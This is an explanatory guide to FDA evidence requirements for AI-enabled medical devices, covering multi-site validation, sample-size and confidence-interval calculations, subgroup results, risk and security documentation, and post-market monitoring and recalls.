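Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, measured how much performance models lose when applied to a different patient population. They used intensive care records from a university hospital in Dresden and from MIMIC-IV, a public US database. They trained models of varying complexity to predict death, length of stay and readmission, then tested them on the other population. When a hospital had enough records of its own, a model trained on them generally did better than one that relied on outside data. Simpler models transferred significantly better than complex ones, which lost disproportionately more performance. Because the study used only two sources, on different continents, it can't show how much of the loss comes from changing hospitals and how much from changing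 countries.

A fixed threshold can make the loss in performance worse. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the model that did best on one public collection of X-rays had a sensitivity of 0.1% on another, so it flagged almost nobody who had the condition. Across the models in that study, the ability to rank patients declined much less than the accuracy of the yes-or-no results.

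A model's performance can drop at a new site because the patients there are harder to assess, even if the model is not faulty. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) examined heart valve patients at five hospitals, four of which showed a gap between internal and external results. When the researchers compared only similar patients, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of the four and remained at the other. A hospital with harder patients still gets worse results, whatever the cause. But this is a good reason to describe the patients at each site in detail, since otherwise a reviewer cannot tell whether the patients were harder or the model learned the wrong thing.

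The FDA draft regards a single test site as generally inadequate and suggests three or more geographically diverse US sites, which would ideally cover different kinds of practice, such as a large academic hospital and a community one. Three sites are few for judging how much performance varies. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated one widely used model on 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems. The chance that the model scored a patient with sepsis above one without ranged from 82% to 92% across the systems. A company that happened to test at only the three best-performing systems would have reported noticeably better results.

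If a company tests its device on patients outside the United States, the FDA asks it to justify using the data by comparing those patients with US patients in demographics and in how common the disease is, how it appears and how it progresses. The company also has to compare medical practice. The agency warns that AI-enabled devices may need a higher share of US test data than traditional devices, because models can be sensitive to local differences that users can't see. If the pneumothorax company wanted to use the Turkish and Bulgarian cases, it would have to explain why results from them apply to US emergency departments. All those patients had a CT scan as part of their care, so they were probably sicker or harder to diagnose than most people who get a chest X-ray, and only 21 had a pneumothorax. The company would do well to ask the FDA before paying for the study.

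### Are the Disease X test sites independent?

The FDA draft ends with a sample public summary for a fictitious device that screens ECGs for "Disease X". The device's training data came from 30,000 patients in two hospital networks, labeled Hospital A and Hospital B. The test covered 25,000 patients in five health systems, labeled A to E in the table of test sites. The summary states that the training dataset was "independent from the test dataset", but it doesn't specify whether Hospital A in the training data is the same as site A in the test.

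It is fairly likely that the letters start again in each list, since the four compatible ECG machines are also called A, B, C and D. But the draft tells companies to identify each site uniquely and refer to it consistently. If the sample follows that rule, two of the five test sites, A and B, also supplied training data, and they account for 41% of the test patients. The sample therefore departs from the FDA's advice either on labeling sites or on keeping training and test sites separate.

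The word "independent" does not resolve this. Some people would use it for different patients from the same hospitals, while the draft's own example of independence is data from "completely different clinical sites". The invented results by site do not resolve it either, although they show no advantage for A and B. In a real submission, a reviewer could check the hospitals' names, but someone with only the public summary could not. The difference can also matter legally. Disease X is a thickening of the heart wall that software detects from an ECG, much like the target of Viz HCM. The special controls for Viz HCM's device type require test sites separate from the training sites.

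One sentence would settle the matter:

> No hospital or health system supplied data for both the test and the training or tuning of the model, and no patient appears in both datasets.

If the training and test sites overlap, the company should name the shared ones, confirm that no patient appears in both datasets, and report results from the new sites separately. Labels such as D1 and T1 would prevent the confusion.

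## Reporting how well the device performs

The validation part of the file contains the plan for the final test, the results, and an explanation of any departures from the plan. Once a company has seen its results, it can nearly always find a threshold, a measure or a group of patients that makes them look better. The FDA's 2025 draft therefore recommends finishing the study protocol and the statistical analysis plan before the study begins, even if the company will only run the software on old records.

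### The protocol and the analysis plan

The protocol describes how the company will select and prepare the cases, who will operate the device, and how the company will keep people from influencing the results. The people using the device should not know the true diagnosis, and the experts who establish the diagnosis should not see the device's output. The company records which version of the software analyzed each patient's data, preferably automatically. If it changes the protocol during the study, it explains the change and justifies any test it repeats. A table accounts for every enrolled patient, so a reviewer can see how many were not included in the analysis.

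The primary endpoint is the result that decides whether the study succeeds. The company sets an acceptance criterion for it in advance and gives a clinical reason for the number. For the invented pneumothorax software, the endpoint might be sensitivity, the share of collapsed lungs it flags, and the criterion might be that the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is at least 80%. The FDA generally does not accept a primary analysis based only on the estimate, because in a small study a device with a true sensitivity below 80% can score above it by luck.

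The criterion largely determines the sample size. A common approximation for the number of patients with the disease is:

n = [1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the criterion and p₁ is the sensitivity the company expects. The 1.96 limits the chance of passing a device whose true sensitivity is only 80% to about 2.5%. The 0.84 gives a device that performs as expected an 80% chance of passing, called the study's power. If the company expects a sensitivity of 88%, it needs about 175 patients with pneumothorax. The invented test set has 2,400 X-rays, so if 5% show a pneumothorax, it includes only 120 such patients. A device with a true sensitivity of 88% would then have roughly a 40% chance of failing. To reach 175, the company could collect 3,500 X-rays or deliberately add positive cases. If it expected a sensitivity of only 84%, it would need almost 750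 positive cases, because halving the margin above the criterion roughly quadruples the number required.

The analysis plan must also account for multiple endpoints. If success on any one of them would count, each extra endpoint gives the device another chance to pass by luck, so the company must set stricter limits. If the device must meet all of them, a lucky pass is no easier, but the study needs enough patients to meet every criterion at once. The plan also names the subgroups the company will analyze. The draft's list includes sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease features, clinical site, equipment and, where it matters, users' skill.

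The results section then reports every planned analysis, including the disappointing ones. Where feasible, the company also tests precision, which is how much the output varies across repeated measurements of the same patient. Precision covers repeatability, the agreement between measurements under the same conditions, and reproducibility, the agreement when the operator or equipment changes. It matters for software that photographs skin lesions with a phone, where a small change in angle or lighting may change the answer. The FDA does not expect precision studies for every device, since repeated X-rays, for example, would expose patients to radiation for no medical benefit.

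### Testing the model alone or with its users

A standalone test compares the device's output with the reference standard, without a clinician's involvement. A reader study compares clinicians who use the device with clinicians who don't, because a radiologist may dismiss a correct mark made by the device or accept a wrong one. The choice between the two depends mostly on what the device does and how much of the decision it leaves to a person.

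| What the device does | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Works largely on its own | Standalone accuracy |
| Flags patients for follow-up from an ECG, like Viz HCM | Standalone accuracy, and a check that users understand the flag |
| Marks possible abnormalities on an image for a radiologist | A reader study, with standalone results alongside it |
| Measures a quantity that an accepted method can also measure | Agreement with that method, and a precision study |
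| Predicts a later event | Data that follow patients over time, and a check that predicted risks match what happened |

For some devices, a reader study is almost unavoidable. The special controls for medical image analyzers, such as software for finding breast cancer on mammograms or nodules on chest X-rays, require results showing that the device improves readers' performance. The special controls for Viz HCM's device type don't require this. Viz.ai's study tested only whether 16 clinicians could use the product and understand its output, so it doesn't show whether doctors find more disease with Viz HCM than without it.

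FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a final guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in radiology, explains how to run a reader study. Several radiologists interpret a set of cases with and without the software. Having every radiologist read every case gives the study the most statistical power for a given number of cases. The usual control is the same radiologist working unaided, but a company can also use double reading by two radiologists or the predicate device.

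The reading procedure should match the intended use. If the software offers a second look, the radiologist reads the image and records a judgment, then sees the software's marks and may revise that judgment. If the marks are visible from the start, the radiologist reads the same cases in two sessions, once with the marks and once without. The FDA recommends spacing the sessions at least four weeks apart, so that memory doesn't affect the second reading, and randomly assigning cases and reading conditions.

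For each case, the radiologist might first decide whether to recall the patient and then rate the level of suspicion from 1 to 100. The decisions give sensitivity and specificity, and the ratings give a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher rating than one without it. The FDA recommends an ROC measure for the primary analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as a secondary endpoint. Both are useful because a larger area does not prove that radiologists make better decisions at the threshold they use in practice.

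A study in routine screening would need a very large number of patients to collect enough cancers, so the guidance allows companies to enrich the set with diseased cases or cases that are hard for clinicians. It advises against choosing cases according to how the software performs on them. Enrichment also changes how people read, since a radiologist who finds a tumor in every third image is probably more alert than one who finds a few a month. The difference in performance between aided and unaided reading is therefore more reliable than either figure alone.

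The statistical analysis has to account for variation among both radiologists and cases. If 12 radiologists read 200 cases twice, the study has 4,800 readings but only 200 patients and 12 radiologists. Treating the readings as 4,800 independent observations would make the confidence intervals much too narrow.

This guidance does not cover software that only moves urgent images up the queue, like the hypothetical pneumothorax product. The FDA suggests that makers of such software ask the agency what evidence they need. Standalone accuracy and the time from image to flag are the obvious things to measure, since the radiologist still reads every image. If the company later adds a marker showing where the lung has collapsed, it should expect the FDA to ask for a reader study.

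### Four measures and their intervals

The draft's Disease X summary has enough numbers to illustrate the usual performance measures. Heart ultrasounds determined which of the 25,000 test patients had the disease.

| | Has Disease X | Does not have Disease X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,200 true positives | 3,400 false positives | 7,600 |
| Not flagged | 800 false negatives | 16,600 true negatives | 17,400 |
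| Total | 5,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |

(The draft's own results table misprints the total as 2,500 and garbles one of the intervals, so a company should not copy its numbers without checking them.)

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the device flags: true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 4,200 / 5,000 = 84%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly passes over: true negatives / (true negatives + false positives) = 16,600 / 20,000 = 83%.
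- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are right: true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 4,200 / 7,600 = 55.3%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged people who really are free of the disease: true negatives / (true negatives + false negatives) = 16,600 / 17,400 = 95.4%.

All four measures require an output that is clearly right or wrong, and a paragraph written by a generative model often isn't. Devices that produce a number, like Caption Health's software for estimating how much blood the heart pumps out, need other measures, such as the average size of the error.

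A different sample of 25,000 patients would have given slightly different results. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a large sample, a good approximation is:

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the measured proportion and n is the number of patients in the denominator. For sensitivity, n is the 5,000 patients with the disease, not all 25,000, and the interval is about 83% to 85%. For PPV, n is the 7,600 flagged patients, and the interval is 54.1% to 56.4%.

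The device met both of the sample study's primary endpoints, which required a lower limit of at least 75% for sensitivity and at least 50% for positive predictive value.

A performance estimate can be wrong even if its confidence interval is narrow, because the interval accounts for chance differences between samples of similar patients but not for errors in the reference standard or for test patients who differ from those in practice. The interval will also be too narrow if some patients contribute several ECGs and the company treats each ECG as coming from a different person. The draft recommends statistical methods that account for repeated ECGs, such as repeatedly resampling whole patients.

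### The same device at 5% prevalence

Prevalence, the share of people who have the disease, was 20% in the Disease X study, and the sample summary assumes the same rate among the device's intended patients. At that rate, out of 1,000 people, the device would flag 168 of the 200 with the disease and 136 of the 800 without it, or about 0.8 false alarms for each correct flag.

Now suppose a clinic uses the device on 1,000 people of whom 50 have the disease. At the same sensitivity, it flags 42 of them and misses 8. At the same specificity, it also flags about 162 of the 950 healthy people. Only 42 of roughly 204 flags are right, so PPV falls to about 21%, and there are almost four false alarms for each correct flag. The general formula is:

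PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The device would fail its 50% endpoint by a wide margin, although the software has not changed. By this formula, its PPV drops below 50% when fewer than about 17% of patients have the disease. To reach 50% at 5% prevalence with the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 95.6%, cutting false alarms by nearly three-quarters.

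A prevalence of 20% may well be too high for this device. Everyone in the study had a heart scan within 30 days after the ECG, and doctors usually order such a scan because they suspect a problem. The sample model card, however, describes the benefit as screening where heart imaging may not be available, and people screened there are likely to be healthier on average. Sensitivity and specificity can also shift, since milder disease is often harder to detect. The 21% is therefore only approximate, but it is still a much better guide for that clinic than 55%.

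Positive predictive value (PPV) is an awkward endpoint for a study of old records, because a company can raise it by including more patients with the disease. The plan should state the prevalence expected in actual use and explain where that figure comes from. If the prevalence in the test set is different, the company should recalculate PPV for the expected prevalence, as was done in the FDA's summary for Viz HCM. About 9% of the patients in that test had the disease, and 199 of 224 flags were correct, a PPV of 89%. The published PPV is 13.7%, the value expected at a prevalence of 0.2%.

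### The wrong figure in the comparison with the predicate

The Disease X sample is a 510(k) summary, so it compares the new device with a predicate. The comparison table lists a sensitivity of 87% for the new device and 82% for the predicate, with the conclusion that the new device performs better. But the 87% comes from development data that the fictitious company set aside to check its tuned model. In the independent test, the new device's sensitivity was 84%.

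| Sensitivity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New device, development data | 87% | 83% to 89% |
| New device, independent test | 84% | 82.9% to 85% |
| Predicate | 82% | 78% to 85% |

The substitution changes the conclusion. With the development figure, the new device's sensitivity is five percentage points higher, and a rough calculation from the printed intervals gives a range of 0.4 to 9.6 points for the true difference. With the independent figure, it is only two points higher, and the range runs from about 1.6 points worse to 5.6 points better. The claim of better sensitivity therefore depends on the wrong figure. The claim is also unnecessary, since a 510(k) requires only substantial equivalence.

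Performance figures from development data tend to overstate how well a device works, so companies keep test data separate. The draft recommends testing a device and its comparator on the same patients, so that neither gets easier cases. Nothing in the sample indicates that the two devices it compares analyzed the same ECGs, and the predicate's indications cover a slightly different age range.

A company can avoid this by labeling every figure with the dataset it came from and using only independent results in the comparison table. The FDA (2023) summary for Anumana's ECG software reports internal and independent results separately. The software looks for a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out 40% or less of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. Its sensitivity was 85.7% on records held back from the Mayo Clinic development data and 84.5% in a separate study of four US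 health systems.

### Results for small groups

An overall result can hide a group for which the device works badly. In the Disease X study, Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander patients make up 0.3% of the sample, or 75 people. If 20% of them (15 patients) have the disease and the device detects 13, its sensitivity in this group is 86.7%, slightly above the overall figure. But the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 96%, so the device could be missing more than a third of the patients in this group who have the disease, or hardly any.

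The simple interval formula breaks down with so few people and would give an upper limit of 104%. The Wilson formula works better for small samples:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

In the Viz HCM summary, the device found all nine patients in a group labeled "Other", and the confidence interval for its sensitivity extends to 104.5%, above the possible maximum of 100%. Small groups also make the estimates imprecise. The device found 11 of 15 Asian patients with the disease, so its sensitivity in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 47.6% to 89.5%.

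The Disease X sample gives a sensitivity of 83.6% for the Pacific Islander group, with placeholders for the confidence interval. That figure is impossible with 15 patients, since 12 would be 80% and 13 would be 86.7%. This does no harm in an invented example, but a real company should report the counts next to the percentages so that readers can see how precise the percentages are.

If the company makes a specific claim about a subgroup, such as advertising that the pneumothorax software is reliable in people over 80, the study must include enough of those patients to have the statistical power to support it. If the company makes several such claims, the plan must also adjust for testing them all. If it only reports results by age, the draft calls for a reasonable number of patients in each group, so that the results are meaningful, but not for full statistical power.

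Special controls can require testing to include enough cases from important groups, as those for Viz HCM's device type do, but the FDA has not applied this requirement to every group. The Viz HCM test set had no American Indian or Native Hawaiian patients with the disease, so the summary gives no sensitivity for either group.

Recruiting "reasonable numbers" of patients from a small group can be expensive. To measure a sensitivity of about 85% to within ten percentage points, a company needs roughly 49 patients from the group who have the disease. If the group makes up 0.3% of an ordinary sample and 20% of its members are ill, the company would have to sample about 82,000 people to find them. Recruiting at clinics that serve the group would cost far less. If the company can't do that, it should report the wide confidence interval and acknowledge that it doesn't know how well the device works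 for these patients.

Larger groups can reveal differences worth investigating. Viz HCM found 114 of 152 men with the disease (75.0%) and 85 of 139 women (61.2%). The intervals for men and women overlap slightly, but this does not rule out a real difference. The interval for the difference itself runs from about 3 to 24 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. However, the summary compares many groups, so a few gaps will appear by chance. A cardiologist would probably still want to know that the software missed almost four in ten women with the disease.

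A device can also meet its overall criterion but miss it in one group. The FDA (2026) summary for another Anumana program, which looks for signs of cardiac amyloidosis (protein deposits that stiffen the heart), reports a sensitivity of 78.9% against a target of 75%. Among patients with a body mass index of 35 or more, sensitivity was 66.2%. The summary doesn't include a confidence interval or the number of patients for that figure, so a reader can't judge how precise it is. According to the draft, poor performance in a subgroup can make the device unsafe for those patients. A warning in the labeling may not be enough, and the FDA may authorize the device for a narrower population.

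### A real summary: Bunkerhill ECG-EF

Bunkerhill ECG-EF detects a low ejection fraction from an ECG, and its predicate is the Anumana program for the same condition. The FDA's summary of the Bunkerhill device (2025) reports a test on 15,994 patient records, of which 1,725 showed the condition. The device met all four criteria the company had set.

| Measure | Criterion | Result | 95% interval (Wilson or similar) |
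|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | At least 80% | 82.66% | 80.8% to 84.4% |
| Specificity | At least 80% | 83.20% | 82.6% to 83.8% |
| PPV | At least 25% | 37.20% | 35.8% to 38.8% |
| NPV | At least 95% | 97.54% | 97.3% to 97.8% |

The summary gives each interval calculated by three methods, and the results barely differ because the sample is large. Every lower limit is above its criterion, although the limit for sensitivity exceeds it by less than one percentage point.

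These results are close to those of the Disease X device except for PPV, where 37.2% looks much worse than 55.3%. Nearly all of that gap comes from the difference in prevalence. The same effect makes Bunkerhill's device look better than its predicate.

| Device | Sensitivity | Specificity | Prevalence in the test | PPV in the test | PPV at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease X (fictitious) | 84.0% | 83.0% | 20.0% | 55.3% | 20.6% |
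| Bunkerhill ECG-EF | 82.7% | 83.2% | 10.8% | 37.2% | 20.6% |
| Anumana, low ejection fraction | 84.5% | 83.6% | 7.9% | 30.5% | 21.3% |

Anumana's software has slightly higher sensitivity and specificity than Bunkerhill's but a lower PPV, because fewer of its test patients were ill. A hospital that chose between them on PPV would be comparing the patients more than the products. At equal prevalence, the three devices are almost indistinguishable. (The last column is a calculation from the published figures.)

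For most subgroups, the Bunkerhill summary reports only whether a statistical test found a difference, such as "not statistically significant" for race and ethnicity. This is weak reassurance because the test could easily have missed a meaningful gap. Black patients made up 3.0% of the sample, or about 480 people, and if the condition was as common among them as overall, only about 52 had it. The confidence interval for the device's sensitivity for them would extend roughly ten percentage points either way.

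Bunkerhill's device was less sensitive in older patients than in younger ones, while Anumana's was more sensitive in older patients. Neither summary gives the figures by age group, which a clinic with mostly elderly patients would want. The FDA's reviewers may have seen them, since the special controls for this type of device require subgroup analyses in the submission.

Published accuracy figures also leave out patients whose ECGs the software rejected. Anumana's quality checks excluded 2,040 of 16,000 records, nearly 13%. The draft recommends reporting this share and recalculating the results as if the device had got every excluded case wrong. If the condition was as common among the excluded patients as among the rest, about 160 of them had it. Counting them all as missed would lower the sensitivity from 84.5% to about 74%, below the study's 80% criterion. This assumption is deliberately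 pessimistic, because many rejected recordings are of poor quality, and a clinician who sees an error message knows to repeat the ECG. Bunkerhill's software can also reject an ECG, but its summary omits how often this happened, so nobody outside the company and the FDA can do the same calculation.

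## Documenting risks, security and monitoring after release

The fictitious Disease X device misses 16 of every 100 people who have the disease. In the risk management file, a company explains what harm such errors could do, how it has reduced the risk, and how it knows its measures work. The file contains a plan, the risk assessment and a final report, and the company submits it with the software documents.

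Companies usually manage risk with the method in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The company identifies each hazard and its causes, estimates the risk, adds a control if the risk is too high, and checks that the control works. ISO 14971 is voluntary, as is AAMI CR34971, a companion document on applying it to AI that the FDA also recommends in its 2025 draft guidance.

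The risk assessment covers both normal use and faults, and everyone who handles the device, including installers. Installation can introduce errors that no accuracy test would reveal. For example, the "sex" field in a hospital's records may contain what patients report about themselves, while the model was trained on records of sex at birth.

### A missed case and a misread result

The FDA draft treats missing or unclear information as a source of risk, because a user who misunderstands a correct output can also harm a patient. For the Disease X device, a company might record both a false negative and a misreading of the output as risks. When the device does not flag a patient, its screen shows "Presence of Disease X not likely", followed by a reminder to use clinical judgment.

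| | False negative | Misread output |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The screen shows "not likely" for a patient who has the disease | A clinician takes "not likely" as proof that the patient is healthy |
| Cause | Mild disease, or a recording unlike those in the training data | Haste, or not knowing how often the software misses the disease |
| Harm and severity | Late diagnosis; serious, because untreated disease can lead to dangerous heart rhythms | The clinician cancels a heart scan that the patient needed; equally serious |
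| Control | A threshold that favors sensitivity, and rejection of poor recordings | A screen that shows the miss rate and asks about symptoms and family history |
| Evidence that the control works | Sensitivity of 84% in the independent test, with results for each ECG machine | A usability test in which clinicians decide what to do for a high-risk patient with a negative result |

The two hazards are linked. If nobody would have ordered a scan for the patient anyway, a false "not likely" leaves that patient no worse off than before. The device does harm when a clinician relies on the result and skips a scan. A rough estimate of the probability of serious harm per test is therefore:

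P = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × r × h

Here r is the share of missed patients whose clinician skips a scan because of the result, and h is the chance that such a patient comes to serious harm before anyone finds the disease. Suppose prevalence is 5%, r is 50% and h is 2% (the last two are invented). Then P is 0.05 × 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 8 in 100,000 tests. If a clearer screen lowered r to 10%, P would fall to 1.6 in 100,000. To get the same reduction from the model, the company would have to raise the model's sensitivity from 84% to 96.8%, which is probably much harder. A company will seldom know r and h well, so it should explain how it estimated them.

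The FDA's sample wording for flagged patients also needs revising. It begins "Presence of Disease X" and then advises further evaluation to establish a diagnosis. At 5% prevalence, about four in five of those statements would be false. "Possible signs of Disease X" would be more accurate. A caution in the manual would help only those who read it, while rewording the result removes a cause of error. This fits ISO 14971, which ranks safer design above warnings.

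### Usability tests as evidence

How much usability testing the FDA expects depends on whether the device has a critical task, one that could cause serious harm if a user does it wrongly or not at all. If it does, the company carries out human factors validation, in which representative users perform the task under realistic conditions, and normally submits a report. If it doesn't, the company can choose another way to show that its controls work. According to the FDA draft, the company should then describe the protocol and analysis plan it fixed in advance and justify its method.

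The test has to show that users can both find the information and apply it. Asking cardiologists whether a negative result rules out Disease X is a weak test because the question reveals the answer. A better test would present the case of a patient with fainting spells, a family history of the disease and a "not likely" result, and record whether the cardiologists order a scan. For more complex devices, the draft suggests a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the output and what they did next. Companies should also test any heat map or other display meant to explain the model's reasoning, since a poor one can seriously mislead users.

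These tests are usually small, and Viz.ai's had 16 clinicians. If 16 people all perform a task correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as about 17%, because at that rate 16 successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time. Small tests are good at finding confusing screens, but a company needs a larger study to support a claim that only 10% of clinicians will over-rely on a negative result.

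### Security documents for the AI parts

An attacker who can alter the training data may cause the model to learn something false, which is called data poisoning. Someone who can alter the input, such as an X-ray, may cause the model to misclassify it. Attackers can also copy a model or extract private information from it. The FDA draft also lists overfitting, bias and performance drift as threats, although these are effects an attack can have.

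The company covers these threats in the security documents it already prepares for the device, such as the threat model and the security risk assessment. At a minimum, it explains how fuzz testing and penetration testing address the risks to the model. In fuzz testing, testers send the software malformed data to see whether it fails safely, and in penetration testing they try to break in. The company also describes its controls, including who can access the data, any encryption, and how it removes patients' identities.

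Training a model on deliberately altered examples is a security control that can make it harder to trick but also less accurate on ordinary patients. The final performance test should therefore use the model trained this way. Under the draft, companies would also explain how they managed the trade-off. Some of the draft's suggestions are less useful than others. For example, it lists watermarking as a defense against forged data but describes it as a way to prove who owns a model, which would do little for patients.

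Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes some of this documentation compulsory. The maker of a "cyber device", broadly one that contains software and can connect to the internet, must submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities discovered after release and a list of the device's software components. The draft refers to security guidance from 2023, but companies should now use FDA's final guidance from February 2026, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*. The agency updated it to match new rules on quality systems, as In Compliance's *FDA Publishes Updated Guidance on Cybersecurity Premarket Submissions* explains.

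### The quality system since February 2, 2026

A quality system is the set of procedures and records a manufacturer must keep for designing a device, handling complaints, correcting faults and approving changes. Much of the material for a submission should already be in it. If engineers record each change to a model as they make it, the company can describe the tested version without reconstructing its history.

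On February 2, 2026, the FDA replaced most of the quality system requirements in part 820 of its regulations with a reference to ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for quality systems in the device industry. It also kept or added a few provisions of its own. If ISO 13485 conflicts with US device law, US law prevails. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) states that the rule "now specifically requires risk management". The old rule mentioned risk analysis only as part of design validation.

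The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar overall, so a company that complied before should not have to start again. Inspections have changed more. The FDA has retired its former inspection method, and inspectors can now ask for internal audit and management review reports, which the old rule generally exempted from inspection.

The 2025 draft on AI devices still cites the old section numbers. The main ones correspond roughly as follows.

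| Subject | Old section of part 820 | ISO 13485:2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Management responsibility | 820.20 | Clause 5 |
| Design validation | 820.30(g) | 7.3.7 |
| Design changes | 820.30(i) | 7.3.9 |
| Products that fail their specifications | 820.90 | 8.3 |
| Corrective and preventive action | 820.100 | 8.5.2 and 8.5.3 |

The FDA doesn't generally check compliance with these rules when it reviews a 510(k), though it may ask for details if they bear on how well the device will keep working. PMA applicants have to submit more. On October 27, 2025, the agency issued a draft guidance on what they should include, *Quality Management System Information for Certain Premarket Submission Reviews* (FDA, 2025). *FDA Issues First Draft Guidance in the Countdown to QMSR* (Lenz, 2025) notes that the draft also covers humanitarian device exemptions, a route for devices that treat or diagnose rare conditions.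 Manufacturers objected that the FDA was asking for too much, according to *Industry sees overreach in FDA’s QMS draft for premarket filings* (McCarty, 2026). The FDA's page labels the document a draft that is not for implementation. Once final, it will replace guidance from 2003. A company preparing a PMA should check the draft's status before deciding how much to send.

### What a monitoring plan contains

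A device can perform worse after release even if nobody changes it. Hospitals buy new scanners, patient populations change, and a software update elsewhere in the hospital can corrupt the incoming data. Users may also start to trust the device more than they did in the study. In its draft, the FDA asks for methods to detect such changes and assess their effect on safety, a plan for correcting problems, and a procedure for telling users. It doesn't specify how often to check for changes or what threshold should trigger action, so the company has to choose both and justify its choices. A plan for the invented pneumothorax software might look like this.

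| What the company measures | How often | What triggers action | Whom it tells first |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray machine models and missing data | Daily | Any machine not listed in the labeling | The hospital's technician |
| Time from image to flag | Weekly | A median above five minutes | The hospital's IT staff |
| Share of images flagged | Monthly, by hospital | A change of more than a third | The company's engineers |
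| Sensitivity, judged against radiologists' reports | After every 100 confirmed cases, by hospital | A result below 82% | The company's safety team, then the radiologists |
| Whether radiologists open flagged images first | Quarterly | A drop of ten percentage points | The hospital's lead radiologist |

The measures that are easiest to collect can miss the most dangerous changes. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 emergency chest X-rays a month, 20 of which show a pneumothorax, and the software normally flags 60 images. If its sensitivity falls from 88% to 78%, it misses two more patients a month and flags about 58 images. The monthly count typically varies by seven or eight through chance alone, so staff couldn't detect the decline from the number of flags.

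Measuring sensitivity directly is slow. By the same formula that sets the sample size for the final test, the company needs about 97 confirmed cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. This hospital would take almost five months to collect them. Combining data from ten similar hospitals would cut the time to about two weeks, but if the problem affected only one of them, the combined sensitivity would fall by just one percentage point.

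The company can easily check this product's results because a radiologist reads every image. The reports are imperfect evidence, though, because the radiologist has seen the flag and may also miss a small pneumothorax. The device for disease X is harder to monitor. Clinicians will mostly scan the patients it flags, so the company will find false alarms but few missed cases. It could pay for scans of some unflagged patients, but at 5% prevalence only about one in 100 of them would have the disease.

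Having a monitoring plan and submitting one are separate matters. The draft advises every manufacturer to have a plan as part of its quality system, and to submit it if the company relies on monitoring to control a risk. Whether the FDA can insist on seeing it depends on the route to market:

- For a 510(k), the FDA generally does not require a plan unless the special controls for that device type call for one.
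- In a De Novo decision, it may make a plan a special control.
- For a PMA, it may make a plan a condition of approval.

Reporting serious incidents is mandatory on every route. A manufacturer generally has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or about a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. It has ten working days to report a correction or removal that it began in order to reduce a health risk. If the manufacturer fixes the problem by changing the model, it may also need a new submission, unless the FDA has authorized that kind of change in advance.

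### Recalls and the failures nobody reports

Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA authorized between August 1995 and August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), and half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorization. The share eventually recalled will be higher, because many of the devices were still new when the study ended. A software recall often means installing a corrected version rather than taking the product off the market.

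An earlier study, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), found a somewhat higher recall rate of 6.3%, or 60 of 950 devices authorized through November 2024, as MedTech Dive reported. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause.

The 2025 and 2026 studies both linked recalls to limited clinical evidence, but the 2026 results support this only weakly. Devices with no information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with a much higher rate or a slightly lower one. Missing information also doesn't prove that the company did no study. In the 2025 study, most recalled devices had not been through clinical trials, but this is less striking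 given that most AI devices come to market through the 510(k) route, which often doesn't require a trial.

Incorrect use looks more worrying, because devices with reports of it had an estimated recall rate 3.33 times as high as devices without them, although the interval is wide (0.97 to 10.71). This lends some support to the FDA's emphasis on usability and clear information. Ren and colleagues also found more recalls among devices flagged by a tool that monitors safety reports, but this is partly circular because such reports can prompt recalls.

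Recalls and incident reports both depend on someone noticing a problem. A nurse can see when an infusion pump stops, but when ECG software misses a patient's condition, the result looks like any other negative result, and the patient may not get a diagnosis for years. Even then, the doctor may not connect the delay with the software. The FDA draft says that users may be less likely to notice a decline in performance if a device is highly automated, or if it predicts something that a different clinician will follow up.

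It can also be unclear whether an error counts as a malfunction, which in device law means a failure to meet specifications or perform as intended. The Disease X device will miss some patients even when it works as specified, so a single miss is weak evidence of a fault. Someone would have to collect and compare many cases to detect a fall in sensitivity from 84% to 70%. Incident reports aren't enough for this because they don't show how many patients the device assessed.

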